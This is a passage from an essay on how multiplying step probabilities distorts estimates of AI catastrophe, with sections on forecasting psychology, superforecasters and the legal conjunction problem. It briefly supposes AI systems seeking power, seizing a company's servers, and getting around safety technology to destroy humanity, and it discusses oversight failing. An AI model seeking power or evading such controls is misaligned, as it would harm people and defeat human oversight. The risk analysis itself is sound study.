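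The party example works because people often miss parties and we know why. Nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI, so we have much less reason to trust a list of the ways one could. But the original paper had already considered several odd cases, including competing AI systems, sheer luck, and humans who upload their minds and merge with AI. This somewhat supports the claim that four broad stories cover most of the possibilities, even if some don't fit neatly.

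### When one safeguard affects another

Grossi thinks the four stories depend on one another more than the image of separate slices suggests. The best way to monitor powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. So if alignment fails, some methods of oversight do too.

Grossi starts with the moderate optimist, who gives each story a 50% chance of success. Suppose half of oversight's chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. Oversight's chance then falls to 25% once alignment has failed, which raises the total risk from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. If a third of oversight's chance comes from methods that need aligned AI and another third from banning dangerous research, only a third of it is left after alignment and the ban have both failed, and the total risk is 10.4%.

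But the moderate optimist's 50% for oversight was already supposed to be conditional on the other three stories having failed. If it was, lowering it again counts those failures twice. Grossi's correction is right for someone who chose 50% without thinking about what those failures would mean, which is easy to do when every story gets the same round number.

Grossi also tries adding a catch-all story for everything nobody has thought of. Giving it 50% halves the risk to 3.1%. If we then find that the catch-all consists of four separate stories and give each 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible way to choose a number for the catch-all, and so perhaps none for the total either.

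The fall to 0.39% mainly shows that giving 50% to everything unknown is a bad rule. A coherent person who gave the catch-all a 50% chance would divide that 50% among the four stories unless they had learned something that made survival more likely. Someone who can't choose an exact figure may still be able to set limits. If they think the unknown stories have at most a 30% chance of saving us, they can say that the moderate optimist's risk is between 4.4% and 6.25%.

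Grossi's criticism of linear models is harder to answer. In a linear model, each safeguard succeeds or fails in turn, but trying to use one can weaken another even if the attempt fails. Grossi gives the example of nuclear accidents, which turned people against nuclear power. Research money may then have dried up, delaying safer reactors and leaving older ones in use. Similarly, a failed attempt to ban AI research could leave people with outdated methods for controlling powerful AI when it arrives.

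Suppose, starting from the alignment fan's numbers, that a campaign for a ban raises the chance of a cultural plateau from 20% to 30%, but the loss of research money lowers the chance that oversight works from 40% to 30%. The campaign then slightly increases the risk, from 21.6% to 22.1% (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7), even though it makes a ban more likely.

Cappelen and colleagues describe an effect in the opposite direction, where better oversight makes a ban less likely. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets around the technology and destroys humanity.

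The product rule can handle these effects, since we can account for them in each conditional probability. But one set of conditional probabilities applies to only one set of plans. To compare two policies, we have to estimate the probabilities for all four stories separately under each one.

### The fallacy in reverse

Suppose two people are discussing whether a company could build superintelligence safely. One thinks it could if it took more care. The other lists 24 changes this would require, including tests that the AI can't recognize as tests, managers willing to cancel a profitable product, and rivals willing to wait. The optimist gives each change a generous 95% chance. But 0.95²⁴ is about 0.29, so a safe outcome now seems unlikely to the optimist, who was nearly certain of each change.

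This is the multiple-stage fallacy with the conclusion reversed, and each of Yudkowsky's three complaints could apply. A company that has made the first twelve changes is serious about safety, so each of the rest may be much more likely than 95%. At 99% each for the last twelve, the overall probability rises to 48%. Some of the changes may also be unnecessary. If only twelve are needed, the overall probability is 54%. Finally, 95% may be too low for every change, even though it sounds high. At 99% for all 24, the overall probability would be 79%.

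Part of the case against oversight in *AI Survival Stories* is that safety methods depend on fallible people and machines, and even a small risk can build up over thousands of years, as it did in Harms's year-by-year example. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every decade, the chance that oversight never fails is about 98%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that AI will keep making AI safer, but they expect new abilities to get ahead of safety methods from time to time, and think enough of these dangerous periods would eventually destroy us. Their conclusion depends much more on that forecast than on how many years oversight has to last.

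We can write almost any outcome as a list of things that must all happen, so the form of an argument doesn't show which outcome is more likely. Asking what happens if one item fails is more useful. If a company skips one of the two dozen changes and the other 23 still prevent a disaster, that change wasn't necessary. The long list is a good reason to worry if skipping any one of them would lead to disaster.

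A similar dispute took place in the philosophy of religion. Alvin Plantinga argued that the historical case for Christianity suffers from "dwindling probabilities". The case depends on the claims that God exists, that God would want to reveal something to humanity, that Jesus rose from the dead, and several others, and the probability that all of them are true falls with each added claim. Timothy McGrew replied that evidence for a later claim can also support an earlier one. Good testimony that someone rose from the dead would also be evidence that God exists, so we shouldn't settle on a probability for God's existence before considering that testimony.

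The same is true of evidence about AI. If an AI system that a company had released tried to seize control of the company's servers, we should raise the probability of the fourth of Carlsmith's six steps, which is about deployed systems seeking power. We should also raise the probability of the third, that safe systems are much harder to build.

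## How well people estimate chains of steps

Yudkowsky's criticism rests partly on claims about psychology. He thinks people avoid probabilities near 100% and don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough to reflect that the earlier steps have happened, so their overall estimates come out too low. Psychologists have studied related habits since the 1960s. Some of their results support him, but others show that people who judge a whole chain at once tend to overestimate its probability.

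### Judging the whole chain at once

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between bets. One bet won if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red and half white. A second won if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was only 0.9⁷, or 48%. A third bet won if they drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the first bet to the third, although the third had a 52% chance of winning.

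A likely explanation is that people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little, so they overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. For the same reason, someone who guesses the overall probability of a multi-step argument without multiplying the probabilities of its steps will tend to guess too high. The three bets had nearly equal chances of winning, however, so the experiment shows the direction of the error but not its size.

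*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports larger errors. They questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimates (geometric means) were 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

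AI researchers have made a similar mistake. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which researchers expected machines to do all human tasks sooner than they expected machines to do AI research, which is itself a human task.

These findings count against Yudkowsky's advice to stop multiplying, at least if people would rely on an overall impression instead. A story in which each step explains the next is the kind of conjunction whose probability people overestimate. But the experiments tested only direct judgments, so they don't show whether multiplying would correct the error or overcorrect it.

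### How a list changes the estimate

Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives one reason to expect overcorrection. They asked Stanford students to estimate the probable cause of a randomly chosen American death. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. Unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The true figures were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so judging causes separately improved the estimate for natural causes but made the estimate for unnatural causes much worse.

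If the effect carries over to arguments about AI, naming each step that might fail makes safety seem more likely. Suppose an argument has six steps, each with a true 10% chance of failing, and naming them raises each estimate by a quarter, to 12.5%, about the same increase as for natural causes. The estimated chance that all six steps hold then falls from 53% to 45%. This bias is too small to explain most disagreements about AI risk. Listing many routes to catastrophe would instead raise the estimate.

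People also tend to overlook whatever a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people how often various problems would explain a car's failure to start. With a full list, people gave about 8% to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several important causes, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. The finding supports Yudkowsky's complaint about overlooked routes, and it applies equally to overlooked survival stories.

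Allyn-Feuer and Sanders unintentionally provide another example. They list 20 futures without transformative AI and two with it, and suggest that 2/22, or 9%, could be a neutral starting estimate. They then admit that someone who listed 20 futures with it and two without could just as easily start at 91%.

### Imagined evidence and middling numbers

Yudkowsky's suspicion that people condition too weakly has some support from experiments with poker chips. Ward Edwards describes a typical one in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 are red. The bag is 97% likely to be the mostly red one, but people typically say 70% to 80%.

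The same habit of reacting too weakly to evidence would lower the score of a multi-step argument. In the earlier example of the hard and easy worlds, four successes should make someone 99% sure that the world is hard, so the fifth step has a probability of 0.89. Someone who was only 80% sure would put it at 0.78. But people don't always react too weakly. Kahneman and Tversky found that a vivid description of a person can make people nearly ignore how common that kind of person is. We expect people to learn even less from imagined successes than from the real chips in Edwards's example, but these experiments didn't test that.

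People may prefer middling numbers partly because they are answering in percentages. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when given in odds instead of percentages, as if 5% had become one in 20 million. The reader suspected that percentages draw people toward numbers between 1 and 99, and wondered whether experts would show the same effect.

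Even if they do, their totals wouldn't always be too low, as in the earlier example with one very unlikely step.

### Studies of decomposition

A fairer test compares people who estimate something directly with people who estimate its parts. Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin ran this test with unknown quantities in *Divide and Conquer?* (1993). They found no evidence that splitting a quantity into parts improved people's accuracy or their calibration, which is how well their confidence matches how often they are right.

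In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Estimating the parts of a quantity and multiplying them helped when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of its size. For more familiar quantities, it often made the answers worse.

AI catastrophe is unfamiliar, but that is only a weak reason to split it into steps. When people estimate a quantity in parts, they can guess one part too high and another too low, and the errors partly cancel. Probabilities leave less room for errors to cancel. If a step's true probability is 98%, an estimate can be at most two points too high but up to 98 points too low. So careless errors can lower the score of a long chain of nearly certain steps, even when people don't favor high or low guesses.

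Direct forecasts of AI progress can be quite good over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were further off on a test of simple computer tasks, where they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. But a test score a year ahead is much easier to forecast than a catastrophe decades away, and nobody in this comparison multiplied steps. To test Yudkowsky's charge properly, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to estimate either the whole or the steps, for many events whose outcomes will soon be known.

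### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's premises

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The company Good Judgment asked a group of them to estimate Carlsmith's six steps, and Carlsmith discusses the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). These are their medians beside his original numbers:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
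|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. These two figures can differ even if every forecaster is consistent, so the gap may not be the bias Yudkowsky describes, although it resembles it. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One gives 90% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 50% and 50%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each step is 50%, and the product of those medians is 25%.

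In that example the product is the higher figure, as it was in the superforecasters' first answers. When 21 of them worked individually in September 2022, the product of their median estimates for the steps was about 0.9%, while their median estimate for the total was 0.3%. After they had discussed the questions as a team and others had joined them, the product was lower than the median total.

The totals from more than half of the 21 forecasters matched the product of their own steps, apart from rounding, so they had probably just multiplied. A few gave quite different totals. One put 15% on the whole argument although their steps multiplied to 0.4%, and another put 12% on it although theirs multiplied to 16%. A third gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three steps and 5% for the total, although all six steps multiplied to less than 0.01%. This person had probably given the later steps unconditional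 probabilities, so even very good forecasters can apparently make the first error on Yudkowsky's list.

However, the group's total is low mainly because it gave disempowerment only 5%, not because its estimates were middling. If the superforecasters had hedged by saying 50% for that step, the product would have been ten times higher, at 2%.

Good Judgment also asked each forecaster whether multiplying gave a different answer from the one they would have given directly. This check is useful, but forecasters who have just worked through six steps can hardly ignore them when giving a direct answer. A simpler pair of questions gives a better comparison. The superforecasters put 40% on artificial general intelligence arriving by 2070 and, if it did, 6% on loss of control over it causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the product for the six steps,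 but the extra 130 years could account for much of the difference.

Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of his own view but didn't move far toward the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on such distant questions. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth step, which he considers largely a question of ethics. If his 95% for that step replaced their estimate, the product of their estimates would be 0.5%.

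Superforecasters also give low estimates when nobody splits the question into steps. In the tournament, their median probability of AI killing over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 2.1%, compared with 12% for AI experts. A participant later complained that people in their part of the tournament had barely argued.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the median concerned participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. Both groups were estimating the total risk, so the gap can't come from multiplying steps.

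### A ten-step forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest's definition required AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less, which they took to mean $25 an hour. They call this transformative AGI. They give each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and repeat the exercise for 2100:

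| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| 2. AI learns jobs faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| 3. Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| 5. Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't delay it | 70% | 90% |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
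| 8. War doesn't delay it | 70% | 90% |
| 9. Pandemics don't delay it | 90% | 95% |
| 10. Depressions don't delay it | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

The 0.4% is a forecast of economic change, and a catastrophe may require much less. The paper mentions scenarios in which an AI does one terrible thing, such as designing a deadly virus, where its hourly cost would hardly matter. So the paper's conclusion that the dangers won't become pressing within twenty years doesn't follow from the 0.4%.

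Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask, "Is our framework a trick?" They admit that multiplying ten uncertain numbers is almost certain to give a low result, and cite Silver's forecast for Trump as a warning. But they say they haven't overlooked other routes, because their steps don't assume any particular algorithm. They also say their probabilities are conditional. For example, they expect faster construction of chip factories and a greater risk of war in a world close to transformative AGI than they would otherwise, with the difference in construction speed being large. They use the 41% estimate for 2100 to show that the method can give a high number.

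The 2100 calculation does show that, but it uses much higher probabilities and drops a step, so it can't show that the numbers for 2043 are right. The defense also leaves out Yudkowsky's third error, the preference for middling numbers. The paper's own text strongly suggests this error, since one of its stated principles is to avoid extreme confidence, and it explains the 70% for war partly by saying that it is hard to be more than 80% confident. But this preference can't explain most of the low total, because ruling out all five possible delays would raise the product only to 1.1%.

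Critics also questioned the order of the steps. If the first five have happened by 2043, then no war or pandemic prevented them, so the last five should barely lower the overall probability. The calculation makes sense only if the first five estimates assume that nothing interrupts progress, and both readers and authors can easily lose track of that assumption.

### The forecast after three years

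The forecast can't be settled before 2043, but several of its steps already look different. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the first step, on algorithms, a 60% chance, which now looks low. They pointed to slow progress on tasks that seemed much easier than general intelligence, such as walking, driving and reading medical scans. Hospitals still need radiologists, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts, after a period of doubt in 2025, began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, though such predictions can be wrong.

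The estimate for the second step looks even more pessimistic. The paper argued that humans learn most jobs through years of practice, one attempt after another, and that AI would need a faster way to learn. It suggested simulated tasks, huge collections of recorded work, and many copies learning in parallel. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, objected that parallel learning was already the dominant practice. Developers have since used all three methods to train agents for computer work. It is less clear how well the methods will work for jobs that require physical skill or long experience with particular people.

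The third step lowers the total the most. The paper estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, which would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on the chips of 2023. Costs would have to fall by about five orders of magnitude, and the paper forecast that better chips would provide one or two of these. It treated the amount of computation AI would need, compared with a brain, as almost entirely unknown, so it spread its probability evenly over ten possibilities, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than a hundred thousand brains.

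Today's agents can do a day's programming for a tiny fraction of $250,000 an hour, so the brain was a poor guide to the cost of that kind of work. Algorithms have also improved faster than many forecasters assumed. According to a review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a well-known earlier forecast assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at 30% a year, but a little over six at 200%. Although much of that progress concerns the cost of training a model, and making an AI work cheaply in every job is harder than making it a cheap programmer, 16% is now hard to defend.

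The need for robots is the best remaining reason for caution. The paper calculated that AI would need about 40 million new robots a year to do a tenth of the world's work, and production of humanoid robots is far below that. Readers who think transformative AGI doesn't need robots can set this step to 100%, but that raises the original total to only 0.7%.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) implies growth of about 2.5 times a year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an older Epoch figure of seven months. If chips improve by about half every year, as they did between two of Nvidia's main models before 2023, the number of chips is growing by about 70% a year. The paper gave only a 10% chance of reaching the production level that 15 years of 58% growth would bring. But fast growth is much easier to sustain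 for a few years than for 15, because AI chips began with such a small share of advanced chip production that they could expand by taking factory space from phones and laptops, and that space will run out.

No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI progress since 2023, but those three and a half years are weak evidence about the next sixteen. A larger weakness in the paper's estimates for these delays is the assumption that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043 at all, will probably come in the last few years of the period, which leaves plenty of time for something to go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that readers who expect it within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimates of the risk of delay. The arrival date of the algorithms therefore affects the probability of nearly every later step, because an early arrival leaves more time to build chips and robots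 and less time for a war to interrupt the work.

Suppose someone now gives the first five steps 90%, 90%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The product is 19%. The paper puts the chance of avoiding all five delays at 38%, which lowers the total to 7%. If an early arrival raises that chance to 60%, the total is 12%, about thirty times the original forecast. Most of the increase comes from the first three steps, where the paper misjudged how AI would learn and how much computing power it would need.

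## The same problem in court: each element or the whole claim

A court has to decide who wins, whereas someone who forecasts AI catastrophe can just publish a probability. Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about how courts should combine uncertain findings about several facts.

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove several elements, for example that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach caused an accident, and that the plaintiff suffered damages. The usual civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", which American courts call a "preponderance of the evidence". Scholars usually write it as a probability above 50%, and they often put the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, at 90% or 95%.

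### The conjunction problem

*The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) gives the example of a jury that thinks the three elements of negligence are independent and each 60% likely. Every element is more likely than not, but the probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

If the plaintiff only has to prove each element, she wins with a claim that is probably false. In 1,000 cases like hers, if the jury's probabilities are accurate, 784 defendants would pay despite not being liable. If she has to prove the claim as a whole, she loses, even though she has proved every element. The 784 defendants then pay nothing, but the 216 plaintiffs with valid claims also get nothing. Scholars call this the conjunction problem, and they disagree about who should win.

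The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the problem famous in 1977, although the law professor Laurence Tribe had noticed it a few years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives a version with two independent claims at 70% each, which together come to 49%. Cohen concluded that ordinary probability theory doesn't apply to trials, because he thought it dealt with events that recur, and a trial is about something that happened once. But degrees of belief apply to single events too, so the uniqueness of a past event isn't a reason to give up the product rule. Cohen proposed an alternative, which he called Baconian probability. Few scholars adopted it, though his criticism of ordinary probability influenced many.

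The problem also arises in criminal trials. Idaho's standard instructions for first-degree murder list five elements. If the elements were independent and each were 90% likely, the defendant would be only 59% likely to be guilty.

### How the law divides a claim

If proof of each element is enough, the verdict can depend on how the law divides the claim. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the defendant negligently injured the plaintiff. If this is a single element, the plaintiff loses. But it could be split into two elements, whether the defendant was careless and, if so, whether the carelessness caused the injury. If the jury puts each at 63%, the plaintiff wins on the same evidence, even though the chance that both are true is still about 40% (0.63 × 0.63).

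Lawyers really do divide negligence in different ways. A common list has four elements (duty, breach, causation and damages), but some writers combine them into three or two. The number makes a large difference when the elements are independent:

| Independent elements | Probability of the claim if each is 60% likely | Probability each needs for the claim to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
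| 2 | 36% | 71% |
| 3 | 22% | 79% |
| 4 | 13% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 93% |

Some scholars infer from figures like these that each extra element makes a claim harder to win. Schwartz and Sober, citing the law professor Richard Friedman, reply that rewording a claim doesn't change the evidence for it, so its probability should stay the same. The same should be true when someone regroups the steps of an argument about AI. If a claim that is 60% likely is split into parts with equal conditional probabilities, each probability has to be 77% for two parts and 88% for four.

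An element that adds a new fact makes a claim harder to prove. In *Virginia v. Black*, the US Supreme Court held that a law against burning a cross on another person's property was unconstitutional unless it also required prosecutors to prove an intent to intimidate. Prosecutors then needed evidence of the defendant's purpose as well as of the burning.

### What judges tell juries

The law contradicts itself only if its rules make proof of each element sufficient and also require the whole claim to be probable. Schwartz and Sober investigated how often this happens by surveying pattern jury instructions, the standard wording judges can use, from 55 American states and federal circuits.

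The District of Columbia's negligence instruction lists three elements and tells jurors, "If [Plaintiff] proves each element, your verdict must be for [Plaintiff]." A jury that follows this must find for the plaintiff in the 60% example. Yet the District's general instruction says that whoever makes a claim has the burden of proving it. Illinois tells jurors that their verdict "should be for the plaintiff" if each listed proposition has been proved, and doesn't separately mention the whole claim.

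Other instructions are harder to interpret. In the federal Eighth Circuit, jurors must find for the plaintiff "if all the following elements have been proved". Here "all" could mean each element separately or all of them together, just as an airline's rule that all your bags must weigh less than 20 kilos could apply to each bag or to their total weight. To find for the plaintiff, Alaska's jurors "must decide it is more likely true than not true that" the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff was harmed, and the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. This could set a threshold for each item or for the whole list. It also doesn't say that jurors must find for the plaintiff if the threshold is met.

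Schwartz and Sober read "each" and "every" as applying to the elements separately, but they accept that "all" can refer to the elements together. On that reading, proof of each element is enough under 11 of 47 sets of civil jury instructions and 15 of 45 sets of criminal ones. The rest could also be read to require that the whole claim be probable.

These counts cover only the standard wording. In *The Declining Utility of Analyzing Burdens of Persuasion*, the evidence scholar Ronald Allen (2018) cites jury instructions from an antitrust case, which an appeals court approved. In effect, they required the jury to find for the plaintiffs if the plaintiffs proved two elements. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that courts sometimes treat proof of each element as enough for the plaintiff to win.

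Verdict forms can have the same effect. On one California form, jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent, then whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, and then how large the damages are. They are never asked whether the whole claim is probable. A juror who answers yes to the first two questions with 60% confidence in each cannot directly find for the defendant, although they could put the damages at zero. Schwartz and Sober acknowledge that such forms make it less clear that most courts avoid the problem.

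### Making proof of each element necessary but not sufficient

Their own solution, which the law professor Dale Nance had suggested in 1986, is to drop the assumption that proving every element is enough to win. The plaintiff must still prove each element, but she must also show that the whole claim is more likely than not true.

The list of elements then serves as a quick test, because a claim can't be more probable than its least probable element. A jury that puts causation at 40% can stop there and find for the defendant. If every element passes, the jury still has to judge the claim as a whole, which is where the plaintiff in the 60% example loses. Schwartz and Sober think jurors can judge how believable the plaintiff's whole account is without multiplying probabilities, and use the list to check that no required fact is missing or too doubtful.

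The main objection to judging the claim as a whole is that it makes winning too hard for plaintiffs, who would need about 79% on each of three independent elements to reach 50% overall. Schwartz and Sober think this objection rests on a mathematical mistake, because several uncertain facts are usually less likely together than separately. They are right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle what the law should require. They accept that an easier rule might do some good if research showed that juries find for defendants too often.

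Charles Nesson, another evidence scholar, defended the easier rule. He thought that once jurors find an element probable, they should treat it as established and put aside their remaining doubts. This amounts to rounding each 60% up to 100%, so the plaintiff in the example wins. Nesson argued that verdicts deter wrongdoing better when they state what happened instead of what probably happened. But with two independent elements at 60%, the plaintiff would win on a claim that is 36% likely, a result the law professor Kevin Clermont called "embarrassing for the law".

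Allen agrees with Nance that proving the elements is necessary but not sufficient. But he doubts that anyone can judge the probability of the whole claim without knowing what the other side says happened, which is the idea behind relative plausibility.

### How much dependence helps the plaintiff

The 21.6% figure is correct only if the elements are independent, and Schwartz and Sober argue that they rarely are. A breach requires a duty, so if there was a breach, the duty is practically certain. Careless conduct also makes an injury more likely. American courts admit evidence only if it changes the probability of a fact that matters to the case, so the facts in a well-constructed case tend to support one another.

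In an example with two elements, they suppose that fault is 95% likely if causation is true. Causation then needs a probability of only about 53% for the whole claim to pass 50%. The three elements at 60%, however, must be strongly dependent for the whole claim to pass 50%. If the first stays at 60% and the other two each rise to 90% once the earlier ones are true, the claim is 48.6% likely and the plaintiff narrowly loses. She narrowly wins, at 50.8%, if those two rise to 92% each.

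Some elements hardly affect each other. To convict someone of possessing a gun as a felon, prosecutors must prove both the possession and the earlier felony conviction, and neither seems to make the other more likely. This rarely matters in practice, because the earlier conviction is easy to prove.

Dependence between elements can also lower the plaintiff's chance of winning, as it lowered the total in the brain emulation example. In a fraud case, a buyer may have to prove that the seller knew a statement was false and that the buyer reasonably believed it. If the falsehood was more obvious, the seller is more likely to have known about it, but the buyer's belief is less reasonable. The two elements may therefore be less likely to both be true than if they were independent.

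Courts have learned to be careful about assuming independence. In a 1964 Los Angeles robbery case, prosecutors relied on a couple's unusual appearance. A mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of six features, including a black man with a beard (1 in 10) and a man with a mustache (1 in 4), and calculated that a random couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of having all six. The jury convicted, but the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction because nobody had shown that the features were independent, and men with beards often have mustaches. The frequencies also didn't come from any reliable method. Treating the features as independent hurt the defendants because it made an innocent match look too unlikely, but treating the elements of a claim as independent usually hurts the plaintiff because it makes the whole claim look too unlikely.

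Dependence therefore often reduces the conjunction problem but does not remove it. Allen calls the conjunction effect "a feature of the world" and criticizes attempts to explain it away. If a verdict is right only when several findings are right, each doubtful finding adds a chance of error.

### Clermont's weakest-element rule

In *Death of paradox*, Clermont gets rid of the multiplication. He uses fuzzy logic, which measures how well a description fits instead of how likely it is to be true. For example, a somewhat sloppily drawn circle is better described as belonging to the set of circles to a degree of 0.9 than as having a 90% chance of being a perfect circle, since we can see that it isn't one. Clermont thinks that fault, consent, good faith and many other legal concepts come in degrees like this.

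In fuzzy logic, a combined statement is as true as its least true part. A claim with elements at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.6. A claim with three elements at 0.6 also scores 0.6, as would one with ten, so the plaintiff wins either way. In *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, Clermont (2018) argues that the law already works this way and that people have misunderstood it.

Schwartz and Sober examine one of Clermont's examples. Tom is 60% likely to have committed an act, and whoever committed it was at fault to a degree of 0.7. Clermont scores Tom's legal fault at 0.6 because he decides that a degree of 0.7 is enough to count as fault, which leaves no doubt about that element. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the example provides no reason to replace it.

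Their reply works because the two numbers measure different things. If everyone knows how Tom behaved, the court can decide whether it was bad enough by choosing where to draw the line, but it can't decide that way whether Tom was there or whether a chemical caused an illness. When several such facts are uncertain, the weakest-element rule gives the highest probability the whole claim could have (Fréchet's upper bound). That is the correct figure only if the other elements are certain to be true whenever the weakest one is.

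Clermont moves further from probability in his later work. In *A Theory for Evaluating Evidence Against the Standard of Proof*, he prefers degrees of belief that don't have to add up to 1. A juror with very little evidence could believe a claim to a degree of 0.3, disbelieve it to a degree of 0.2, and leave the remaining 0.5 uncommitted. The uncommitted part shows how thin the evidence is, which a single probability doesn't. But measuring belief this way doesn't make three doubtful facts more likely to all be true.

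### Measuring support instead of probability

The statistician A. P. Dawid suggested measuring how strongly the evidence supports a claim by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the three independent elements were each 50% likely before the trial and the evidence raised each to 60%. The odds of each element rose from 1 to 1.5, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. The probability of the whole claim rose from 12.5% to 21.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The evidence therefore supports the whole claim more strongly than it supports any one element.

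According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafal Urbaniak showed in reply that the ratio for a combined claim can also be lower than the ratios for its parts. Even a claim that scores high on Dawid's measure may be improbable. To avoid mistakes, a court needs to know how probable the claim is given the evidence, not only how much the evidence has raised its probability.

### Changing the threshold

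Nance has proposed that proof of each element is necessary but not sufficient, and has also suggested that the standard of proof should vary with what is at stake. *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine 2024), a University of Chicago dissertation, summarizes the second idea as demanding stronger proof when the punishment or the sum of money is larger.

A simple way to set such a threshold is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes are. If making an innocent defendant pay is as bad as turning away a plaintiff with a good claim, the plaintiff should win whenever her claim is more than 50% likely. If turning her away is worse, the threshold should be lower. The plaintiff in the 60% example, whose whole claim is 21.6% likely, should win only if turning away a good claim is more than about 3.6 times as bad as making an innocent defendant pay (0.784 / 0.216 ≈ 3.6).

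This explains why a court might sometimes accept an improbable claim, but somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is. Allen complains that Nance never says what probability would count as "clear and convincing" evidence, the intermediate standard that courts use in some civil cases. Even with a flexible threshold, the court needs a separate rule, such as the one Nance proposed in 1986, to decide whether to apply the threshold to each element or to the whole claim.

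### Juries of several people

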